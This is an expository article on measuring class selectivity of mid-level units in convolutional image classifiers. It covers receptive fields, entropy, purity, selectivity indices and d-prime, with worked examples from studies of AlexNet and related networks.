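# Class-selective mid-level units in convolutional networks: object parts and object classes

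## Convolutional units, patches, classes and parts

A convolutional neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of pixels and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "airplane" or "cat". It computes the scores through layers of simple detectors called units. Training on labelled photographs sets the numbers inside these units, and nobody specifies what any one of them should respond to. Yet some units partway through a trained network respond mostly to images of one class, and the image patches that activate them most strongly often look like parts of an object, such as a dog's face, a wheel or a leg. Calling such a unit a "wheel detector" that the network uses to recognise cars makes several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

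### From image to feature map

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. In the first layer of AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels resemble the pattern of the weights, such as a dark edge leaning to the right. The filter then moves four pixels, a step called the stride, and the network repeats the calculation across and down the image. A rectifier turns negative sums into zero. The resulting grid of 55 by 55 numbers is the filter's feature map, and its values are high wherever the image contains that edge. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*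 (2020) compares this arrangement to simple cells in the first visual area of the brain, where cells tuned to the same line orientation respond to many different places on the retina.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each producing one feature map. The second layer's filters run over this stack of maps instead of over pixels, so a filter can respond to a combination of edges and colours. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 maps of 13 by 13 numbers, which pooling reduces to 6 by 6. This pooled output is called pool5. Three fully connected layers follow, whose units have no position in the image. The last layer has one unit per class.

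The word "unit" has more than one meaning in this literature. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treat each of the 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers in pool5 as a unit, but call only 256 of them functionally unique, because all the positions in one map share a filter. The smaller count is the useful one for questions about selectivity, and a unit is then one filter with its whole feature map. Each position in the map is one place where the network has applied the filter. The 256 numbers at a single position, one from each map, can also serve as a description of one region of the image.

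### Receptive fields

Each position depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The definition in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) is the set of input pixels that have a path through the network to the unit. The size of this region follows from the design of the network alone. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for a network whose layers have filter widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …:

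r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Each layer widens the receptive field by one less than its filter width, multiplied by the spacing in image pixels between adjacent positions in its input. In AlexNet, the first convolution covers 11 pixels. The pooling layer after it is 3 wide and its inputs are 4 pixels apart, so it adds 8, making 19. The second convolution adds 32 and its pooling layer 16, for a total of 67. The three remaining convolutions and the last pooling layer add 32 each, so the receptive field of a pool5 position spans 195 pixels of the image's 227-pixel width.

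The same paper gives the left edge of the patch as pixel −P + u × S, where u is the position in the map counted from zero, S is the combined stride of all the layers, and P is the combined padding, the blank border that the layers add around their inputs. For pool5, S is 32 and P is 64. Position 2 therefore covers pixels 0 to 194, and position 3 covers pixels 32 to 226, the last pixel of the image. Positions nearer the edge of the map extend into the blank border and depend on fewer image pixels.

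These figures overstate the area that a unit responds to. A pixel near the centre of the field has many more paths to the unit than a pixel at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the effective field using the images that excited a unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and recorded how much the unit's response changed. Large changes marked the spots that belong to the effective field. They then centred the resulting maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In AlexNet trained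 on ImageNet, the measured width was about 37 pixels at pool2 (against 67 in theory), 60 at conv4 (against 131) and 70 at pool5 (against 195). The measured pool5 field therefore covers about an eighth of the theoretical area.

The difference between a unit's theoretical and effective receptive fields matters when judging units by their patches. A patch cropped to the theoretical size shows most of the photograph, so almost any unit that responds somewhere on a car will seem to be selective for cars. Patches that look unrelated at full size may also look alike at the centre. For the feature clusters in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015), the pool5 patches resemble one another more closely inside the effective field than as wholes.

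### Which layers are mid-level

"Mid-level" refers loosely to the convolutional layers between the early ones, which respond to edges and colours, and the layers that do the classifying. In AlexNet this usually means conv5 or pool5, and sometimes conv3 and conv4 as well.

VGG-16, from 2014, has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, interspersed with five pooling layers. Work on object parts often uses the fourth pooling layer, pool4, where each position has a receptive field of 100 pixels by the formula above. *DeepVoting* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2018) used vehicle photographs scaled so that each object's shorter side was 224 pixels. At this scale, the average labelled part was also 100 pixels across, so pool4's receptive field matched the average size of a part.

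ResNets, introduced in 2015, are much deeper and add shortcuts around groups of layers. They have four stages, and the term "mid-level" is used more loosely for them, since it can refer to any of the middle or later stages. Theoretical receptive fields help little in choosing among these, because the last layer of the 50-layer version has a receptive field of 483 pixels, wider than the images it normally receives.

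### Collecting a unit's strongest patches

The standard way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by the unit's highest response, and cut out the patch where that response occurred. Girshick and colleagues did a version of this with about 10 million candidate regions from images outside the training set. They sorted the regions by one unit's response, dropped those that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and displayed the top sixteen. They did not average the patches, because an average would blur together the different kinds of thing that one unit may respond to. Among the pool5 units they show, one responds to people, one to text, one to red blobs, and one to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

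Such a ranking can only turn up what the image set contains, so the choice of images matters. Six datasets recur in this field:

- ImageNet, in its 2012 contest version, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object classes, and most of the networks at issue learned from it.
- Places, in its 2014 version, has 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as bedroom and art gallery.
- PASCAL VOC is a much smaller collection of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes.
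- PASCAL-Part adds outlines of object parts to PASCAL VOC images.
- Broden, compiled in 2017, merges several collections with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes.
- CUB has nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with marks at the beak, wings and other body parts.

### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

The image patches that activate a unit most strongly show only how it behaves at its peak. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, point out that if a filter's ten strongest inputs are all cats, we still do not know how it responds to other cats. We also do not know what else activates it slightly less strongly.

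A fully selective unit can be called a grandmother cell, a term borrowed from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have conjectured that the brain contains cells that respond only to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. In a network, a grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else. Nearly all of its strong responses must be to cats (high precision), and it must respond strongly to nearly all cats (high recall, or hit rate). A unit that responds only to Siamese cats seen from the front may have perfect precision and still miss most cats.

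The opposite extreme is a distributed code, in which information about the class is spread across several units and no single unit carries much of it. Zhou and colleagues use scenes as an example. Beds, lamps, walls and windows each occur in more than one kind of room, but together they make a bedroom.

AlexNet's output layer is at the grandmother-cell end of the scale by design, since each unit stands for one class. These units are still imperfect grandmother cells, because AlexNet often misclassifies images. Training does not require conv5 units to stand for single classes. After inspecting pool5, Girshick and colleagues guessed that it combines a small number of class-tuned units with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material.

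### Informative patches before deep networks

The idea that a middle-sized piece of an image may be the best clue to its class is older than AlexNet. Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002), in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*, cut more than 10,000 fragments out of photographs of faces and cars and scored each by its mutual information with the class:

I(C, F) = H(C) − H(C | F)

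Here H(C) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an image contains the class, and H(C | F) is the uncertainty that remains after learning whether the fragment F is present. The score typically peaked for fragments of intermediate size, with a median of 11% of the object. A large piece of a face is good evidence of a face when it matches, but it seldom matches a new face. A tiny piece matches most faces but also many other things.

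Ullman and colleagues also built face detectors that each used fragments of a single size. Small fragments detected 97% of faces but raised false alarms on 30.4% of the other images. Large fragments raised no false alarms but detected only 39% of faces. Intermediate fragments detected 95.6% with no false alarms. Ullman and colleagues distinguish a fragment's score from its weight, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the fragment is to appear in images of the class than in other images. A rare fragment can have a high weight but a low score. The same distinction applies to network units, since a unit can respond only to images of one class yet respond too rarely to be useful.

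A decade later, Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, looked for patches that are representative (they occur often) and discriminative (they differ from the rest of the visual world). Their procedure grouped similar patches and trained a small classifier to tell each group from patches in thousands of random photographs. It then ran each classifier on images held back from training, and the five strongest matches became the new group. The groups settled after four or five rounds. The main version used no class labels. Only a variant for indoor scenes searched for patches class by class, using the other classes as the background.

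Some groups were parts, such as horse legs, some were whole objects, such as plates, and some were only distinctive fragments, such as the corner of a train. Singh and colleagues give a good reason for not looking specifically for parts, which is that "wall" is a clear category to a person, but plain walls have almost no features a detector can use. Agrawal and colleagues later described this line of work as a search for grandmother-cell templates.

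### Class-selective, part-like, both or neither

A semantic part, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is a fraction of an object that has a meaning and that people can put into words. Whether a unit responds to such a part and whether it favours one class are independent properties, which gives four cases:

| | Responds to a nameable part | Does not respond to a part |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one class | The chimney of a train | Blue sky, in a dataset where it mostly surrounds airplanes |
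| Shared among classes | A wheel | A texture or surface quality, such as glints on shiny surfaces |

The chimney and wheel examples come from Zhang and colleagues' six vehicle classes, where only trains have chimneys, while cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes all have wheels. One of the pool5 units shown by Girshick and colleagues responds to glints. The sky example is hypothetical, but the worry is realistic. When Agrawal and colleagues measured class selectivity on PASCAL VOC, they used only the boxes around objects, so that a correlation between a class and its usual background would not be mistaken for a response to the object.

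The table's rows are less clear-cut than they look. A chimney unit favours one class only because the dataset has no houses in it. *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015) uses the wheel as its example of a class-specific patch, because car wheels look different from other wheels and seldom appear in images of anything else. But a "wheel" unit could be shared across classes if it responds to round things with spokes, or specific to cars if it responds to a hubcap under a wheel arch. Some units, such as the one that responds to dog faces and dot arrays, fit none of the table's cells.

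Counting how a unit's responses are spread over the classes (its occurrence distribution) shows whether it tracks a class. Comparing its responses with parts that people have marked in the images shows whether it detects a semantic part. Observation alone cannot show whether the network uses the unit, because a unit may track airplanes faithfully while the layers above it rely on other units that carry the same information. Finding out requires intervening on the unit and measuring what the network loses.

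A unit may be useful even if it does not correspond to a named part. Zhou and colleagues observe that the mouth, eyes and nose are the parts of a face that have functions and names, but the parts most useful for recognising a face may be different. A network that does not have to describe faces in words could divide them differently and recognise them just as well.

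## Counting which classes a unit responds to

To build a unit's occurrence distribution, a researcher runs labelled images through the network, keeps the unit's strong responses and calculates what share of them comes from images of each class. Some of the choices made in this procedure can make the same unit look either highly selective or barely selective.

### Building the distribution

1. Choose a set of labelled images, and decide whether to use whole photographs or only the boxes around objects.
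2. Reduce the unit's feature map for each image to a single response, usually its largest value.
3. Make a cut, either by keeping every response above a threshold or by keeping the N strongest.
4. Count the kept responses that come from each class c. Call this number n(c).
5. Divide n(c) by M(c), the number of images of class c in the whole set, so that common classes have no advantage.
6. Divide each result by the sum of the results for all classes, so that the shares add up to 1.

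Steps 5 and 6 together give the share of class c:

p(c) = [n(c) / M(c)] / Σₖ [n(k) / M(k)]

If step 2 takes the largest value in the map, one small wheel in the corner of a photograph can count as much as a close-up. Summing the whole map instead gives higher values to things that are large or occur many times in the image. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), a study of GoogLeNet, uses the sum. Another option is to skip step 2 and count every position in the map as a separate response.

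With a threshold in step 3, the number of kept responses varies from unit to unit, and a unit that responds weakly to everything may have none. Keeping a fixed number N of responses gives every unit a distribution, but if only thirty images excite a unit, a list of 100 will include seventy images that hardly excite it.

Step 5 matters for PASCAL VOC because its 2007 training and validation images contain 4,690 labelled people but only 215 dining tables. Suppose a unit responds to 47 of the people and 43 of the tables. By raw count, people make up 52% of its responses. But the unit responds to 1% of the people and 20% of the tables, so the corrected shares are 5% for people and 95% for tables. The raw shares are still the right ones for predicting the class of the next PASCAL box that activates the unit. The correction makes the shares of rare classes less stable, since one extra response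 to a table changes the result far more than one extra response to a person.

### Entropy, purity and hit rate

Label entropy measures how evenly the responses spread over the classes:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the classes that have at least one response. The entropy H is 0 bits when all the responses fall on one class, and log₂ K bits when they are split equally among K classes. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of classes, so the responses of a unit with an entropy of 3 bits are as spread out as those of a unit that responds equally to eight classes.

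Purity is the largest share, max p(c), which is the unit's precision for its preferred class. Neither entropy nor purity depends on how many members of the class the unit misses. The hit rate, n(c) / M(c), measures this.

Take a set of 20 classes with 100 images each, and a unit whose 100 strongest images comprise 70 cats, 20 dogs and 2 images from each of five other classes. The entropy is

0.70 × log₂(1/0.70) + 0.20 × log₂(1/0.20) + 5 × 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) ≈ 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.564 ≈ 1.39 bits

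out of a possible log₂ 20 = 4.32. The effective number of classes is 2.6. Purity is 0.70, and so is the hit rate, but the two agree only because N happens to equal the number of cat images. The ten stray images contribute more to the entropy than the seventy cats do. This sensitivity to strays is the main difference between entropy and purity. If the 30 images that are not cats were all dogs, purity would still be 0.70 but the entropy would drop to 0.88 bits. If they came from fifteen classes, two from each, it would rise to 2.05.

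Now suppose that the unit's ten strongest images are all cats. The result then depends heavily on the cut:

| Images kept | Purity | Hit rate for cats | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strongest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 strongest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 2.6 |
| All 2,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.32 | 20 |

A researcher who looked only at the top ten would report a perfectly selective cat unit on the evidence of one cat in ten.

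Class size also limits the scores a unit can get at a given N. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), each class in the contest data has between 732 and 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. Because the validation classes are equal in size, they need no correction for class frequency. But if a study keeps the 100 strongest validation images, at most 50 can come from any one class, so even an ideal unit has a purity of 0.50 and an entropy of at least 1 bit. If the study keeps 100 training images instead, the hit rate is low even for an ideal unit, because 100 images are at most 14% of a class.

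### Entropy over all cuts

Since the cut makes so much difference, one option is to try every cut and plot the results. Juneja, Vedaldi and colleagues (2013) did this in *Blocks that Shout* for patch detectors built without a neural network. Each detector responded to a particular pattern of edges in a block of 64 by 64 pixels, and the task was to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as laundromats and cloisters. Their procedure produced thousands of candidate detectors per class, most of them useless, so they needed a way to pick out the distinctive ones.

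They ran each detector over validation images from all the classes, sorted the matches by score, and computed the entropy of the labels among the top r:

H(Y | r) = −Σ p(y | r) × log₂ p(y | r)

An entropy-rank curve plots the entropy of p(y | r) against r, where p(y | r) is the fraction of a detector's top r matches that come from scene class y. A good detector's curve starts low and stays low for a while, because its best matches come from a few classes. All the curves end at the same height, which depends only on how common each class is, because the last rank includes every possible match. The area under the curve summarizes the detector's performance, and a smaller area is better.

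Juneja and colleagues wanted to keep parts that several classes share, so they preferred entropy to average precision, which scores a detector on how well it separates one class from all the others. A washing machine door, for example, belongs in a laundromat but also appears in kitchens and garages. A gothic arch that appears equally in churches and cloisters has a precision of only 0.5 for either class, but its entropy is still low, at 1 bit out of a possible 6.07.

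Juneja and colleagues used the entropy-rank curve to choose 50 detectors per class, and their system classified 46.1% of the test scenes correctly. Singh and colleagues had earlier reached 38.1% with 210 patches per class. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve, because Juneja and colleagues also changed how they found and trained the detectors.

Agrawal and colleagues used a similar curve for units in AlexNet, with a threshold in place of the rank. For each image, they turned a pooled conv5 unit's map into a list of 36 scores and gave each score the image's label. They then joined the lists from all the images. For a threshold τ, the class entropy is the entropy of the labels whose scores are at least τ. The area under the curve of this entropy against τ, called AuE, measures the unit's selectivity, and a lower area means a more selective unit.

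The two areas weight responses differently. Every response takes up the same width on a rank axis, but on a threshold axis the few responses near a unit's peak can take up much of the width if they lie far above the rest. The area on a threshold axis also grows with the range of thresholds, so units with different peak responses are comparable only if their responses are on a common scale. The definition also does not correct for class frequency, although Agrawal and colleagues applied it to PASCAL boxes, where people vastly outnumber tables.

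To describe a whole layer, they sort its units from the lowest AuE to the highest and average the first k:

MCAuE(k) = (1/k) × (AuE₁ + AuE₂ + … + AuEₖ)

Weighted label entropy, a variant of label entropy, adds up the scores for each class instead of counting labels, so a strong response has more influence than a weak one. Another variant, spatial-max label entropy, keeps only the largest score in each map, so each image contributes once.

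The choice of entropy variant affected their conclusion about fine-tuning. They compared AlexNet before and after fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished network on a new dataset, in this case PASCAL. For the most selective tenth of conv5 units, plain label entropy fell by 1%, weighted entropy by 5.8% and spatial-max entropy by 4.9%. Fine-tuning therefore had a negligible effect on the layer by the plain measure, but made the units noticeably more selective by the other two. In conv3, for the same fraction of units, plain entropy rose by 1.1% and weighted entropy fell by 1.1%. The weighted and spatial-max variants both give less weight to positions in a map where the unit responds weakly, which may be the positions that fine-tuning affected least.

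### Counting classes instead of shares

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, use the number of classes that a unit's strongest images belong to. They studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each unit they take the N images with the highest responses and give each image j a weight wⱼ, its response divided by the unit's highest response to any image. The share of class c is then

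f(c) = (sum of wⱼ over the images of class c) / (sum of wⱼ over all N images)

They add up the shares from the largest down until the total reaches a preset fraction, th. If this takes M classes, the index is

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

It equals 1 when one class is enough and 0 when every image comes from a different class.

The experiments used N = 100 and th = 1. At that setting, M is the number of different classes among the 100 images, and the weights have no effect. The cat unit in the example above has seven classes, so its index is 93/99 = 0.94. With th at 0.9 and equal weights, cats and dogs alone would reach the threshold, and the index would rise to 0.99.

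Setting th to 1 discards information about how the images are divided among classes. A unit with 94 cats and one image from each of six other classes scores 0.94, and so does a unit whose images divide almost evenly among seven classes, although their entropies are 0.48 and 2.81 bits. The index can also be fairly high for a unit that responds to many classes, since on ImageNet a unit with 40 classes among its strongest 100 images scores above 0.6. PASCAL has only 20 classes, so M cannot exceed 20 and the index cannot fall below 80/99 = 0.81, even for a unit that responds at random. Indices from PASCAL and ImageNet are therefore not comparable.

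Label entropy is still used for newer kinds of network. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, apply it to CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activity of one CLIP layer as combinations of 49,152 new features, few of which are active at once, and they measure these features rather than CLIP's own units. For each feature, they take the images that activate it most, add up its responses by class and compute the entropy of the totals. This is the weighted label entropy of Agrawal and colleagues with a fixed number of images instead of a threshold.

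All these measures depend on a cutoff or a series of cutoffs. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) computes a class selectivity index from each class's mean response, which requires no cutoff. Some measures from signal detection theory don't require one either, but they and the index can rank the same units differently.

### Cats, dogs and 120 breeds

A unit's measured selectivity can depend on how finely the dataset divides its classes. PASCAL VOC has a single "dog" class, whereas the contest version of ImageNet has had 120 separate breeds since 2012. A unit that responds equally to all 120 breeds and to nothing else has an entropy of log₂ 120 = 6.91 bits over ImageNet's 1,000 labels, out of a possible 9.97, and a purity of less than 0.01. The 100 images that activate it most strongly would typically include about 68 breeds, which gives an index of about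 0.32 by the formula of Rafegas and colleagues. Merging the breeds into one class lowers the entropy to 0 and raises the purity to 1.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the count at several levels of generality. ImageNet makes this easy because its classes come from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Rafegas and colleagues, for instance, show a unit's individual classes alongside the broader WordNet categories that its images share. *HINT* (2022) links units in several ImageNet networks to concepts that range from "whole" and "animal" down to "canine". However, merging classes creates groups of very different sizes. Dogs make up 12% of the ImageNet labels, so even a unit that responds at random would give about 12% of its responses to dogs, and the correction for class frequency becomes essential.

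The study of GoogLeNet mentioned above measures a unit's relevance to a group of classes directly:

R = (lower quartile of the responses to the group) / (upper quartile of the responses to all other images)

A ratio above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's images excite the unit more than three quarters of the other images do. The unit must therefore respond to most of the group, which entropy does not require. But the upper quartile is unaffected by how strongly the unit responds to the quarter of the other images that excite it most, so a unit can have a high ratio and still respond to a large unrelated group. Some GoogLeNet units that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, because these units detect pose features that both groups share.

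Lim and colleagues add the standard deviation of the class labels as a rough clue to how related the classes are. ImageNet's numbering keeps most related classes together, so a feature that responds to many breeds has high entropy but a fairly low standard deviation. The clue is rough because the gap between two class numbers does not reliably measure how different the classes are.

### Sky around airplanes

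When a sky unit looks selective for airplanes, the count is correct, because the unit does track that class within the dataset. This doesn't mean the unit responds to anything about the airplane. Real networks contain such features. The study of class hierarchy found that background helps GoogLeNet distinguish certain groups, such as fishes and geological formations.

If a researcher uses object boxes to guard against this, as Agrawal and colleagues did, cropping the image to the box before running the network is safer than running the network on the whole photograph and then selecting the positions inside the box. In the whole photograph, a unit's response at a position over an airplane may also depend on the sky around it.

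Boxes only partly solve the problem. An airplane's box has sky in its corners, so a unit that responds to small patches of blue will still respond there. Object outlines, where available, provide a stricter test. Boxes also hide responses to things outside the labelled classes. A unit that responds to dogs and lawns might look like a pure dog unit if the dataset has boxes for dogs but not for lawns. Comparing the counts for boxes with those for whole images would reveal both problems. This comparison is possible on both PASCAL and ImageNet, which has boxes for all its validation images and about 524,000 of its training images.

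Whole-image labels cause a related error. Each ImageNet photograph has one class label, however many things it shows. If a unit responds to a ball in a photograph labelled "beagle", the tally records a response to a beagle.

### Too few images, too many patches

A small N lowers the entropy for two reasons. A unit's strongest responses may really be concentrated in fewer classes than the rest. A few images also cannot cover many classes, and this alone makes the estimated entropy too low on average. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove this bias for the usual method of putting observed shares straight into the entropy formula.

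Suppose a unit's response does not depend on class, and the set has 20 equally common classes. Its true entropy is 4.32 bits. The measured entropy averages about 4.18 bits with 100 images, but only about 2.9 bits with 10 images, equivalent to between seven and eight classes. A researcher could easily mistake the 10-image result for moderate selectivity.

A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2N) nats to the entropy estimate, where K is the number of possible classes and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 20 classes, the correction is 0.14 bits at N = 100 and 1.37 bits at N = 10. This nearly corrects the estimate for the indifferent unit, but at N = 10 it would also add 1.37 bits to the estimate for a unit that responds only to cats, whose true entropy is 0. K should be the number of classes the unit can respond to, which is part of what the researcher is trying to find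 out.

The correction fails with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and only 100 images. The measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but the correction adds 7.2, so the total can reach about 13.8 bits, well above the true maximum of 9.97. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports a similar failure for an information estimate that is too high rather than too low. The Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits when samples were plentiful relative to the number of categories, less than the variation between training runs. It averaged 3.7 bits when samples were scarce, and some corrected values fell as low as −3.2. Arora and colleagues compare several better estimators and advise choosing one based on the amount of data and the type of distribution.

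These estimators assume a random sample, but a unit's N strongest images are not one. A more direct check is to draw N images at random many times, compute the entropy of each draw, and measure how far the unit's entropy falls below these values.

Counting patches instead of images creates the opposite problem, because the sample looks larger than it is. The receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap so much that they cover nearly the same part of the image. Suppose a pool5 unit responds at all 36 positions in two photographs of dogs, and at one position in each of 28 photographs of cats. Dogs then account for 72% of the responding patches, but cats account for 93% of the responding images. Girshick and colleagues avoided some of this duplication by dropping overlapping regions. Juneja and colleagues limited each image to five matches, the best in the whole image and the best in each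 quarter, but the best match overall is usually also the best in its quarter, so it is listed twice.

### What a study has to report

The four measures based on shares or counts of classes differ at almost every step:

| | One response is | Cut | Weight of each response | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | the best match in one of five regions of an image | every rank | equal | area under the entropy-rank curve |
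| Agrawal and colleagues, plain version | one position in the feature map | every threshold | equal | area under the entropy curve |
| Rafegas and colleagues | one image, cropped to the receptive field | 100 strongest | relative response, with no effect at th = 1 | (N − M)/(N − 1) |
| Lim and colleagues | one image | a fixed number of strongest images | size of the response | entropy |

Two studies' results are comparable only if both state which images and labels they used, how many images each class had, and whether they measured whole photographs or boxes. Both must also state how they reduced the feature map, what cutoff they used, how many responses one image could supply, and whether they weighted the responses or corrected for class frequency. If they report entropy, they must give its unit, because the cat example's 1.39 bits is 0.96 nats, and the number of classes, because the maximum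 entropy is 1 bit for two classes and 4.32 bits for 20.

The most useful thing to publish is the raw table of counts per class at several values of N, together with the size of each class. Another researcher can then compute the entropy, purity and hit rate, or merge the dog breeds and recompute them, which isn't possible from a single area or index.

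## Why measures of class selectivity disagree

Different measures of selectivity can give different results for the same unit, even when calculated from the same counts, because they treat errors differently. A unit can fail to respond to images of its class, or it can respond to images of other classes. Some common measures reflect only one of these errors, and others reflect both but weight them very differently.

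The differences between the measures are easy to see for a unit that rarely fires. Suppose the image set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, like ImageNet's validation set. The unit fires on 10% of the images in one class (5 of 50) and on 0.1% of all other images (about 50 of 49,950). Its response is 10 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

### The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index, or CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity), compares two averages:

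index = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's mean response to its preferred class, the class with the highest mean response, and μ₂ is its mean response to all other images. Morcos and colleagues used the index in 2018 when they questioned whether highly selective units matter much to a network.

For the example unit, the means are 1 and 0.01, so the index is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But the unit misses nine tenths of its class, and only 5 of its 55 responses are correct.

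The index is high because it depends only on the ratio of the two means. A ratio of 3 to 1 gives 0.5, and a ratio of 100 to 1 gives 0.98. The class mean can come from moderate responses to every image or from large responses to a few, and the index will be the same. The second mean also shows little about what else excites the unit, because one class with strong responses barely shifts an average over 999 classes. A unit that responds equally to two unrelated classes and to nothing else would score 0.998 on a dataset with 1,000 classes and 0.90 on one with 20.

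### Precision, overlap and the whole ranking

Precision is usually measured on the images that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou and colleagues took the top 60 images for each unit, asked people what the activating patches showed, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the patches showed the same thing. Like purity, this score doesn't count the images that the unit fails to respond to, so in a class of 1,300 training images, a unit can have perfect precision on its top 60 and a hit rate below 5%.

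Localist selectivity is the strictest measure. A unit is localist for a class, or a grandmother cell, if every image of that class excites it more than any image of any other class. A graded version, recall at perfect precision, is the share of the class's images that excite the unit more than any image from outside the class. One photograph that shows the object but carries another label can still reduce this score to zero. Allowing 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes makes the measure less sensitive to such photographs.

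Average precision uses the whole ranking. It is the mean of the precision at each rank where an image of the class appears, so both misses and false alarms lower it. But its chance level is the share of images that belong to the class, which is 0.001 in the example. A score of 0.1 is therefore a hundred times chance on this set but no better than chance on a set with ten equal classes. Average precision also depends only on the order of the responses, not on how much they differ in strength.

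### Hits, false alarms, informedness and d′

Signal detection theory sets a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate, the share of all other images above the same threshold. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The older measure d′ ("d-prime") puts both rates on the scale of a bell curve before subtracting:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left.

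Each rate is a share of its own group, so neither depends on how large the groups are. This is useful for comparing datasets, but it hides how often a response is wrong when the class is rare. The table compares the example unit with a second unit that fires nine times as often on everything:

| | Fires on 10% of its class and 0.1% of other images | Fires on 90% of its class and 0.9% of other images |
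|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Precision over all responses | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hit rate | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Informedness | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 3.65 |
| Average precision | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Localist | no | no |

The index and precision are the same for both units, although one fails to respond to most of its class and the other responds to nearly all of it. Informedness clearly distinguishes the two, but it is 0.89 for a unit when ten out of eleven of its responses are to other classes.

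Researchers also compute d′ by dividing the difference between the two mean responses by a pooled standard deviation, which gives the rare-firing unit a score of 0.46 instead of 1.81. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, a comparison of measures of face selectivity, Lado and Dobs (2025) counted a unit as selective if its d′ exceeded 0.65. The rare-firing unit would meet that criterion only under the earlier definition.

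### AlexNet's units under each measure

Ella Gale and colleagues applied most of these measures to the same units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. This should favour the units, since a misclassified photograph cannot count as a miss. They examined 233 of the 256 units in conv5, 2,738 units in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

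In fc7, 1,487 units, about two thirds, scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on the 60 images that activated them most. Gale and colleagues measured this precision using ImageNet labels instead of asking people. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. The best recall at perfect precision was 0.08, from an fc7 unit with an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97. This unit responded more strongly to at least one image of something else than to 92% of the Monarch butterfly images.

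The highest informedness was 0.91, again for a unit that responds to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of more than 99% for this unit and at least 96% for every unit. These figures are the share of the images a unit responds to that are not of its class. They can't be false-alarm rates in the usual sense, because an informedness of 0.91 requires a rate of 9% or less. Even as a share of responses, 99% is slightly too high. The set contained 1,241 Monarchs and about 720,000 other images. Since 9% of those other images is about 65,000, at most 98% of the responses can be wrong. Even with this correction, the unit is a poor Monarch detector at that threshold.

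The choice of threshold explains much of the error. Maximum informedness uses the threshold that maximizes the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to include 1% more of the Monarchs adds about 12 Monarch images. Informedness still rises if this also adds 7,000 other images, because they are less than 1% of all non-Monarch images. With 1,000 classes, the threshold that maximizes informedness will usually be very low.

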